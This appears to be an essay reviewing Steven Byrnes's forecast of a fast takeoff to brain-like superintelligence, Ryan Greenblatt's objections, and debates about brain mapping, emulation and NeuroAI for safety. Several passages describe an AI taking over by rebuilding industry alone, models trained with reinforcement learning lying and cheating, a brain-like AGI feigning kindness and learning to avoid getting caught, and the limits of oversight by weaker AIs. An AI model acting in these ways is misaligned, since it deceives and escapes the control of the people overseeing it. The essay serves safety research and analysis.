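New mathematical results from LLMs, such as one on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, do not settle this. Proving one theorem is much less than building up a science over centuries, but it is more than many people expected from systems that learn mainly by imitation. Byrnes says that he could be wrong and that others should plan for the possibility that LLMs reach superintelligence.

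### Very little computing and very little work

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He bases this guess largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and defends it in an earlier essay. He expects training to take a thousandth of the operations developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²². Training on a single card might take many months, but he thinks researchers would use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, which is one reason he expects little from regulation.

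He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a fast takeoff through LLMs. "Impressive" here includes helping with AI research, opening up a large new market or simply seeming intelligent, which is a low bar that LLMs passed long ago.

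The number is small because he expects nearly all the work to come earlier. LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. He thinks anything that stopped it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far above any human takes little more.

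Developers would also have easy ways to improve a machine that had reached human level. They could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and combine what the copies learned. Byrnes says anyone who expects slow progress at this stage has to name an obstacle, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could search about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

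Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence in 2014, offered a rough formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing AI research will supply even more optimisation power. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm. Takeoff could then be fast even if AIs did no research on themselves.

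He thinks it would take two years at most. At the other extreme, a system might pass both thresholds in the same week, during a single training run. The developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, so the public would have no chance to get used to weaker versions. It would not know everything at first, but could learn a new field in a day. He compares it to "a million super-speed telepathic scaled-up John von Neumann clones", after the mathematician famous for his quickness.

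One reader doubted that such a system could take over quickly, because it would depend on people for electricity, chips and factories. Byrnes asked him to imagine everyone had died and one AI as clever as von Neumann was left, with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Byrnes argued that it could scavenge parts, build more robots and run more copies of itself. The reader, who had assumed the AI would need the power grid, conceded that without this need it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

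Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years is for the time before any of this starts. He doesn't rule out the early end because LLMs went from their start in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and a new approach would not have to wait for huge data centres. He includes the late end because some problems are just hard. One reader saw no reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years if LLMs stalled, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the algorithm yet. Another replied that researchers could now afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of thinking, at roughly $200,000 each. The second reader still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLMs stalled.

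### Why an LLM's good behaviour would not carry over

Byrnes accepts that LLMs mostly behave decently, and he doesn't think this behavior hides something worse. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes it to how they learn. In pretraining, a network trained on text in which people write a certain word in a certain context becomes more likely to write that word in that context, so it picks up human habits directly, including the decent ones.

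He says brains have nothing like this. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict what the skateboarder will do, but this doesn't send commands to the watcher's legs. People copy others when they want to, and they are less likely to take up skateboarding if they despise the person doing it.

To show how much LLMs owe to imitation, Byrnes makes up figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing it. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Getting to 0.1% takes about 156 doublings, and getting from there to 30% takes about 8. Imitation therefore accounts for 95% of the doublings, a little below his overall estimate of 99%. But doublings may be a poor guide to behaviour, because the last eight make the model useful and could also have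 a large effect on its goals. Byrnes notes reports that models with more reinforcement learning lie and cheat more.

A brain-like AGI would get all its aims from reinforcement learning. If it saw Ahmed queueing for ice cream, it would learn that he wanted some and that queueing was a way to get it. It would not care whether Ahmed was happy unless its reward function gave it a reason to. Most people do care, because they have innate social drives. Byrnes therefore thinks that a brain-like AGI would by default treat people as things to use, and would probably be pretending if it seemed kind.

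Developers might try to train a brain-like AGI on human ratings, as they do with LLMs. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs because the training only has to make some existing habits more common, and developers penalise the model for straying too far from what it learned in pretraining. If they push much harder, the model produces outputs that score well but make no sense, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AGI would start without any useful habits, so it would have to learn all of its behaviour from the rewards. Because its learning algorithm would be so powerful, he expects a flawed reward to produce a capable agent with strange goals. For example, an AI that avoids getting caught could earn the same ratings as one that avoids doing bad things.

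A system that keeps learning also might not stay safe after its developers have tested it. Some researchers hope that weaker, trusted AIs could supervise stronger ones by checking a small sample of their decisions. Byrnes doubts this would work on an AI that had spent six months planning a company, because its latest decision would rest on everything it had learned in that time. The supervisor would almost have to repeat the project to judge that decision.

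He doesn't think sticking to LLMs would avoid these problems. Either LLMs will keep relying on imitation and fall short of superintelligence, and someone will eventually build something else, or developers will make them rely much more on reinforcement learning and lose what now makes them decent. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, though. Programmers could write the reward function directly, and he suspects that the innate basis of human compassion would fit into dozens or hundreds of lines of code.

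Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees about how much would carry over. He thinks training on human ratings, tools for inspecting a network's internal workings, and methods for containing a possibly hostile AI would work for both kinds of system. He also expects the change to be gradual, because developers would use LLMs as components of any new design.

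### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt also wrote the most detailed reply to the argument about speed, in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*. His main point is that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He doesn't assume that LLMs will reach superintelligence.

An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some tasks. Researchers would need time to reduce that, and until they did, the companies with the largest data centres would have a big advantage. Greenblatt expects one of them to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

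He doesn't think a simple algorithm would change this. The core of a modern LLM is also simple, and he says a 30-page guide could explain it, but developing it took many years of research. The brain looks much more complicated to him.

Greenblatt also expects developers to add imitation. Even if the brain makes little use of it, they could adapt the algorithm and train it on a huge number of good human examples, which would make early versions useful sooner. In reply, Byrnes imagined Alice hearing Bob say something odd and asking him what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt said he meant something less crude. He noted that LLMs trained on other people's code get better at many tasks besides reproducing it, and said what matters is whether developers can find some use for the data.

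Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero led to a disagreement about how wide the range of human ability is. Greenblatt noted that Go and chess programs took many years to cross that range. Even for AlphaZero, he estimated that ten times the computing improved play by only 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. Closing that gap of 5.5 would take between 24 and 560 times the computing at those rates, and Greenblatt's own rounded range is 30 to 300. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times the computing.

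Byrnes replied that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs, which used human games and were already fairly strong, and that the new kind of AI corresponds to the program that overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that, under this analogy, LLMs would automate much human work before the new approach arrived, and the new approach would need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. That is very different from a scenario in which a small group needs only a few chips. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect.

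### Evolution's small steps

Another reader objected that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm must have built up from parts that were each useful when they appeared. There might be 20 of these parts, and the genome has plenty of room for that many. Researchers who had copied half would have something that worked, perhaps an AGI that was extremely expensive to run or no cleverer than an unskilled worker. They might then need years to find the rest. The reader admitted that one part could still provide most of the benefit.

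A third reader replied that people may not copy the parts in the order in which they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Rats might also have all the important parts already, in which case later evolution solved problems such as how to supply a bigger brain with blood. A programmer could skip those problems and make the network bigger.

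Byrnes accepted that a partial copy might do something. His claim was about the time after a brain-like system starts to impress people, and LLMs have made people much harder to impress. A half-finished copy that could only do what LLMs already do would attract little attention. He thinks that by the time it could do more, it would be almost complete.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the size of the gap depend on how good LLMs are. As they improve, a copied cortex must be more complete before anyone notices it, so less work remains after that. Better LLMs would also leave the world better prepared than the one Byrnes describes, and might help find the algorithm. Byrnes says he is not sure he would care if LLMs helped find it, because the dangerous period would still come afterwards.

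### The evidence from LLMs

During the exchange, Byrnes asked what had made LLMs more efficient, and he gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If the gains came from a long series of small discoveries, a copied cortex would probably need a similar series, as Greenblatt expects. If engineers got close to the limit of efficiency soon after they had the main idea, a sudden takeoff would be more likely.

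Byrnes relied mainly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with model size. Byrnes concluded that since 2018, improvements to the core algorithm beyond the transformer itself had raised efficiency perhaps tenfold.

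As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2. He suggested that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and tuning to the hardware for 2.5. Together, the algorithms and tuning would account for a factor of only 12.5. He argued that better data would matter less for a brain-like AGI, because such an AGI would not get its abilities from human text.

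MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated much faster progress. It examined models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting improvements made after pretraining. At that pace, the thousandfold inefficiency in Greenblatt's example would disappear in 1.7 to 2.5 years, compared with more than six years at the older estimate of a factor of 3 each year. Even the faster pace would not make the figure of 30 person-years plausible, since a very large industry produced those gains.

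Byrnes doesn't think the history of LLMs is strong evidence either way. He stood by his original argument in February 2026, and in July he made much the same point in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt put the chance of the most extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AIs can fully automate AI research.

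The 3% applies to only part of what Byrnes expects, because he allows up to two years for takeoff. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, so their forecasts overlap. They differ more over who would build superintelligence first and how much warning there would be. Greenblatt expects it to be a company with large data centres, whose earlier systems would already have changed the economy, while Byrnes expects a group that few people had heard of.

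## The case for restricting or reordering the research

If a copied cortex could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, a government that waited until it worked before acting would have little time to respond. Some people who worry about this want to act much earlier, by changing what researchers study or in what order.

### Bostrom's ranking

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that brain-like AGI is the most dangerous of the main routes to human-level AI, partly because its builders might not understand what they had built. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he compared programmers who borrow tricks from the brain to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers, because they might get a working system without knowing why it worked. Programmers who built AI from mathematical principles would have to know what they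 were doing, and he hoped they could prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

Emulating a particular brain takes little theory, but a faithful copy of a decent person would keep that person's values. Brain-like AGI would have neither those values nor a clean design. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2017) drew safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. As designs become more like the brain, they get messier and less safe, but safety rises steeply close to an exact copy of a person because human values come with the copy.

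Bostrom was also wary of work on emulation, because he expected it to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it succeeded. A laboratory that tried to copy a whole brain would learn how parts of it worked, and other people could use that knowledge to build AI that was not an emulation.

He had another reason to prefer engineered AI, according to Eth. Engineered AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity has to survive its arrival either way, and emulating people first would add another risky transition. Eth replied that the arrival of emulations would be fairly safe, and that emulated researchers, who could think much faster than biological ones, could make the later transition to engineered AI safer.

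The case for pursuing emulation first depends on how likely that work is to produce brain-like AGI instead, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose engineered AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it arrives first. If emulation comes first, it adds a 5% risk, but its researchers cut the later risk from engineered AI to 20%, for a total of 24%. If aiming for emulation also has a one in four chance of producing brain-like AGI instead, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the total rises to 30.5%, slightly more than if engineered AI came first.

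LLMs have weakened Bostrom's ranking. He compared brain-like AGI with AI that its programmers understood, and nobody understands the billions of weights in an LLM. If brain-like AGI is still the worse option, it is probably because, as Byrnes argues, LLMs pick up decent habits from human text and a brain-like AGI would not.

### Could emulation come first?

Many people interested in AI safety once hoped that whole brain emulation would be a safer route to AGI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reported an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought it would be. Salamon suggested that psychologists could help choose whom to emulate, and that many fast copies of those people could watch over less humanlike AIs. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for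 creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, she said that a world with emulations would not be stable, but that they might help to build safe AI.

Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser later wrote a report on a workshop connected with the 2011 summit. Byrnes cites it in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) when he says that people worried about AI have usually thought that getting emulation before AGI would be desirable but was unrealistic. In an online thread that discussed the workshop, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one participant had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. They guessed that emulation offered more research that would not help brain-like AI much, though they did not know the field well.

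Eth proposed nanoscale neural probes as a candidate. These would record what happens inside large numbers of living neurons and synapses without destroying the tissue. He argued that emulation probably needs them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Builders of brain-like AGI could more easily do without them, since they need only general principles and can fill gaps with their own algorithms. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had argued that emulation could succeed with automated imaging of dead brains and experiments on neurons. If they are right, the probes would matter less.

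The probes would also speed up brain-like AGI, so Eth had to explain why they would not just help it arrive before engineered AI. Suppose they bring emulation forward by ten years and brain-like AGI by five. If brain-like AGI was due in 2050 and emulation in 2053, emulation would come first, in 2043. But if engineered AI was due in 2050, brain-like AGI in 2053 and emulation in 2065, brain-like AGI would come first, in 2048. Eth thought the good outcome, with emulation first, was more likely because emulation and brain-like AGI draw on the same science and would probably arrive close together. Engineered AI has since advanced so fast that the probes might come too late to change the order in either case.

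*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) is much less hopeful about emulation. It argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI and are unlikely ever to compete with it at mental work. It very roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce risk at a rate of 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Most of that reduction comes from an unlikely scenario in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

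Another 2026 essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, revives the argument about spill-over. It argues that a true emulation would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, because AI developers could use the results. An accurate model of a single neuron might be enough to help them, and even a secret project would probably leak. Machine learning could fill the gaps in a half-finished emulation, but the essay argues that this would add more to the system's abilities than to its humanity, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be good.

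One reader thought a sensible emulation project would start with flies and mice, because researchers could test those emulations against living animals and an emulated mouse would almost certainly not become superintelligent. The reader conceded that emulating a monkey might reveal powerful learning algorithms. Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim for emulation, but he still wants scientists to map the brain's wiring.

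### Byrnes's order of work

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. Eth recommended only speeding up the protective ones. Far fewer people work on safeguards than on the risky technologies, so each extra person makes more difference to safeguards. Vested interests would resist a slowdown, and a campaign for one could lead researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmist.

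Byrnes hopes scientists will work out the steering subsystem first, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, and the cortex's learning algorithm much later. If they worked out the learning algorithm first, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to make them compassionate.

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, rates research programmes out of five stars. It gives five stars to research on social instincts and minus five to research on the details of how the brain's learning algorithms work. A programme to check his own claims about the brain gets only three, partly because careful checking could stray into those details.

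Byrnes thinks neuroscientists do almost the reverse of what he recommends. When a rat learns to seek cheese and avoid electric shocks, a scientist can ask how the reward changes the rat's brain, or why the brain treats cheese as good. His impression is that there are many thousands of papers on how rewards change the brain and practically none that directly address what the brain rewards. Experimenters can study learning without knowing why rats like cheese. He also considers the cortex an easier target, because it repeats much the same design while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits.

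More funding also goes to work on the cortex. Byrnes cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AI safety, and thinks well under 1% of it goes to technical work on anything other than LLMs. That would be less than $1.5 million a year, and Flourish raised more than 300 times as much in one funding round.

In the discussion under the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, its author doubted that this order of work would make AI safe. Byrnes argued that nobody needs a good reward function to build AGI, so studying rewards adds little to AI's abilities. The author replied that such work is probably safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and will probably fail for the same reason. It would not explain, for example, whether a mind keeps its values when it changes itself. Byrnes answered that parents don't solve this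 problem for their children either. The author said children have human values because they are human, and that giving such values to a new kind of mind is a different task.

### What a wiring map would give away

A whole-brain connectome would include both the cortex and the steering subsystem, so it is a good test of whether neuroscience can help explain the steering subsystem without also revealing how the cortex learns. Byrnes thinks it mostly can. The wiring of an adult cortex, like the weights of a trained model, gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule that produced it.

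He also thinks a bigger map of the cortex would add little to what scientists already have. Because the cortex repeats itself, thousands of small studies have examined its common wiring patterns, and atlases show which genes are active in each type of cell in the mouse cortex. The steering subsystem is far less repetitive. Byrnes describes it as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, of which scientists carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of the steering subsystem would help scientists choose which groups to study, though it couldn't reveal the source of compassion by itself.

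Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and that researchers could learn from those structures how to design reward functions for AI. Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

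Flourish is betting that brain data can reveal the learning algorithm. The 2026 essay quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Wiring from a single adult animal may show little about learning, but researchers could also compare trained and untrained animals, or combine wiring maps with recordings of living neurons, as MICrONS did. Byrnes's argument is much weaker for such data. The essay's author also wonders whether the human cortex differs enough from a mouse's to give AI developers new ideas.

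The equipment is not specific to one region either. A microscope that can map a hypothalamus cheaply could probably do the same for a cortex. One reader even worried that the most promising ways to image a living brain in detail reach only its outer few centimetres or less, which would show the cortex but miss the deeper structures. Another replied that ultrasound can reach the whole brain.

Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would therefore give Byrnes most of what he wants for safety at less risk. But he also hopes complete human connectomes will already be available by the time somebody understands the brain's algorithms. Emulation might then follow almost immediately, and with great secrecy and luck there might be a few years with emulations and no other AGI. That plan requires mapping the cortex too. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a whole human connectome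 in the 2030s, and in 2026 he spoke of a bare-bones one in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money was short.

### Who could hold the research back

A researcher who discovered part of the cortical algorithm could keep quiet about it. Some people in nearby fields have tried this, including the participant who gave up decision theory. The 2026 essay's author now thinks that a paper they co-wrote on logical induction, a theory of how to reason about unproved mathematics, probably shouldn't have been published. But people stay silent only if they accept the argument. Eth warned that if cautious researchers left a field, those who remained would be less cautious.

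Secrecy can also hurt safety research. The essay itself says that people who keep their work secret will probably not solve the problem, because it is too hard for a small, isolated group. Byrnes adds that nobody could publish anything on AI safety if even the faintest chance of speeding up AI ruled it out. He thinks the weight given to that risk should be "high but not infinite". The essay gives it much more weight. As a rough example, it rejects cutting a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe within ten years.

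Funders have more power, because neuroscience laboratories are expensive. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage science, funds brain research that it hopes will bring safe AI sooner than unsafe AI. *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting of about 60 people that the institute held in Berkeley. The meeting shows how hard it is to choose such research. One speaker was Dmitri Chklovskii, who is looking for the algorithm a single neuron carries out. One of the institute's grantees, Catalin Mitelut, plans to record the brains and behaviour of rodents and use language models to build an emulator from the data. This plan is close to the gap-filling the 2026 essay warns against.

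The essay compares such a funder to a customer at a used-car lot. The lot probably has a good car, but a customer who can't tell which one is good should shop elsewhere. Other investors want the cortical algorithm itself. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google Ventures had agreed to be a major investor in Flourish.

Journals, conferences and websites that host papers and code could refuse to publish work on how the cortex learns. Neither Byrnes nor the essay's author names any that do. Editors would also have to recognise the dangerous paper. Byrnes says there are already dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, some supported by unimpressive toy simulations. The first correct theory might look much like the others.

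The owners of connectomes could limit who sees the data. According to Rao, one cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 million gigabytes. The whole human cortex at the same resolution would take at least 560 billion gigabytes, so few people could keep a private copy. But if Byrnes is right that more data on cortical wiring would add little, there is not much left to protect. The missing piece is a theory, which somebody might work out from papers already public.

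Limits on data could also harm medicine. Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that detailed maps will reveal wiring "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases, and some of these are likely to be in the cortex. Byrnes's proposal would leave most of that work alone, because he objects to reverse-engineering the learning algorithm, not to maps. The essay likewise opposes only work that would make the brain's algorithms noticeably easier to copy. A blanket ban on cortical maps would harm patients much more than these narrower limits.

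### What the law could reach

Byrnes doubts that governments could stop the research. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post the results online. He calls regulating them "a hell of an ask", and thinks such regulation is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and nobody is responsible for checking it.

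Rules based on training compute could miss a brain-like AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes's guess for a human-level AGI comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/500 of that threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary models. But Greenblatt suggested that an early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. If Byrnes's figure is about right for a lifetime of learning, such a system would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the existing rule would apply.

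Governments could try to control the algorithm itself. Byrnes says that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, that they were useless, and that a court found them unconstitutional. He is probably thinking of the encryption rules of the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled against those in 1999, but it withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards.

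The essay's author thinks even an imperfect restriction could help. A treaty, professional norms and social stigma could make people afraid to share this kind of research and guilty about doing it, which the author expects would delay AGI considerably. Byrnes thinks the world is extraordinarily unlikely to reach that point. He says people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, and almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close.

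A treaty would also have to include China. *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a nationwide effort, under way since 2016, to merge AI with neuroscience, including work on brain-inspired AI and connectomics. CSET recommended that the US government set up a way to monitor foreign science using public sources, which would give it more warning but would not slow the research.

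China's export controls are unlikely to slow this research. On 16 October 2026 its government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents used in defence, and designs for AI chips with stacked parts. It does not mention brain-inspired AI, though a cortical algorithm might fall under a broader entry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so the controls would not cover a published algorithm. They would also not restrict research inside China.

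That is a serious objection to restrictions in any one country, but American restrictions would at least affect Flourish, whose half-billion-dollar search for the algorithm is in New York.

### Campaigns against LLMs

Byrnes worries that public pressure could help the people whose research he considers most dangerous. Campaigns to pause AI mostly criticise LLMs. People who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can join in that criticism and present their own work as safer, claiming it would be more controllable, robust or interpretable. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research already describes it this way.

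Byrnes believes most of them are sincere, and compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. One researcher he mentions was trying to invent a new kind of AI at a university, went through a training programme for AI safety researchers, and returned to the same kind of work for more money at a nonprofit nominally devoted to safety. Byrnes fears that such people will convince their colleagues and government regulators as well as themselves. He still supports warning the public about AI that isn't based on LLMs, but expects such warnings to delay AGI only slightly.

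## The case that studying the brain makes AI safer

Some neuroscientists argue in detail that brain research could make AI safer, though Byrnes distrusts people who say this about their own brain-inspired AI. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate eight ways to do it. They start from the fact that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, usually cope with unfamiliar situations, and can cooperate. They say they prefer proposals that improve safety without adding much capability.

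One of the co-authors, Adam Marblestone, makes a narrower case in Asterisk. He thinks AI researchers have largely worked out how to build networks and have them learn from errors, but know much less about which signals should drive the learning. He expects studying the brain to help more with that question.

### Vision that odd inputs don't fool

An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that nobody notices, and an image-recognition network will confidently label it a microwave. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers make many such pictures and train the network on them. Mineault and colleagues considered copying the brain's resistance to these changes instead. Researchers would record neurons in an animal's visual cortex while it looked at pictures, then train a network both to name the pictures and to match that activity.

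Training networks to match brain activity makes them somewhat more robust. In one experiment, matching the responses of 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex raised a network's accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5%. But most such experiments used undefended networks for comparison, so Mineault and colleagues ran a harder test on simple artificial data. In place of a brain, they used a teacher network that already resisted attacks. Under attack, a student network with ordinary training got 45% right. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, which developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing. Real brain recordings are noisy, and in a second test, on small photographs, the benefit shrank and then vanished as the team added noise to the activity the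 student had to match.

Other researchers have borrowed an idea from the cortex without using any recordings. Cortical neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and these variations are correlated across neurons. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how altered images changed the activity in one layer of a small network. They then added random noise with the same correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. The noise raised accuracy on motion-blurred images from 30% to 64%. Under a medium-strength attack, accuracy with noise was 57%, compared with 74% for adversarial training. Noise based on one everyday distortion, such as blur, rarely helped with another.

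It isn't clear that a robust network has to resemble a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks resembled one another closely but matched monkey visual cortex poorly. But Mineault and colleagues cite other comparisons in which robust networks matched brains better than ordinary ones. Predicting brain activity well doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that ordinary networks predicted brain responses about as accurately as robust ones, but tiny changes to the image changed the ordinary networks' predictions far more.

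### Brain scans as training data

Developers train AI on what people write, choose and do. Mineault and colleagues suggest adding recordings of the brain activity behind this behaviour, especially for things that people find hard to explain or might hide, such as moral judgements and malice. A model could then learn how a person reached an answer as well as the answer.

Brain recordings would have to compete with ordinary behaviour, which is much cheaper to collect. The roadmap cites an estimate that many kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10 bits of information per second. The best results the roadmap lists for recordings are about 13 bits per second for electrodes implanted in the brain and 7 for functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow from outside the skull. The roadmap also reports one attempt to tune language models on scans of people making moral decisions, which found no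 benefit, perhaps because there was too little data.

More recent work shows that scans can improve a model's language skills. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) used scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They retrained three small language models to keep predicting the text while becoming worse at predicting the scans. Control models had the same training with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker. Models tuned towards the scans beat the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original models did better than the tuned ones.

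Researchers call a model's ability to predict brain activity "brain alignment", which is easy to confuse with alignment to human values. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that brain-tuning improved this ability by up to 50% and required only a fifth as much scanning of each new participant. It does not show that a model became more honest or less likely to cause harm. So far, the clearest benefit of brain data for language models is greater capability.

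### Reading networks and emulating brains

Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what neurons do, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their methods. To find out what a visual neuron responds to, an experimenter shows an animal lines at many angles and plots how strongly the neuron fires. Researchers tested an artificial network with curves in much the same way and found a family of units that detect them. They then hand-built a circuit that did the same job. Another borrowed method splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Strengthening one feature made a version of Anthropic's Claude keep talking about the Golden Gate Bridge.

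Methods from neuroscience can help people find and correct dangerous behaviour in AI. Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the insights from neuroscience, though they think many more ideas are still worth trying. Some methods won't be useful, because neuroscientists designed many of them for small, noisy samples of neurons, whereas an AI researcher can read every weight and repeat an experiment exactly.

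Bostrom argued that an emulation of a person's brain would keep that person's values. People might also find an emulation easier to predict than other AI, but it is much further away. Mineault and colleagues estimated that imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 of the fastest electron microscopes of 2024. They also discuss a cheaper substitute, a network that learns to predict a person's brain activity and behaviour and then controls a virtual body. They admit that nobody knows whether such a copy would inherit the person's restraint as well as their abilities.

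### How a few circuits might produce compassion

The proposal closest to Byrnes's own work is to find out how human social instincts operate. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem produces the shame, but it has no concept of a scientist. The cortex learned that concept after birth, and the genome could not specify in advance which neurons would represent it.

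Byrnes gives a possible solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk, just as it has one for skittering spiders. When one of the detectors for people fires, it turns on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person". Small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and the nearby amygdala, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the cortex. After you have seen a few real spiders, hearing that one is behind you is enough to cause alarm. In the same way, thinking of an absent friend can turn on the signal for another person.

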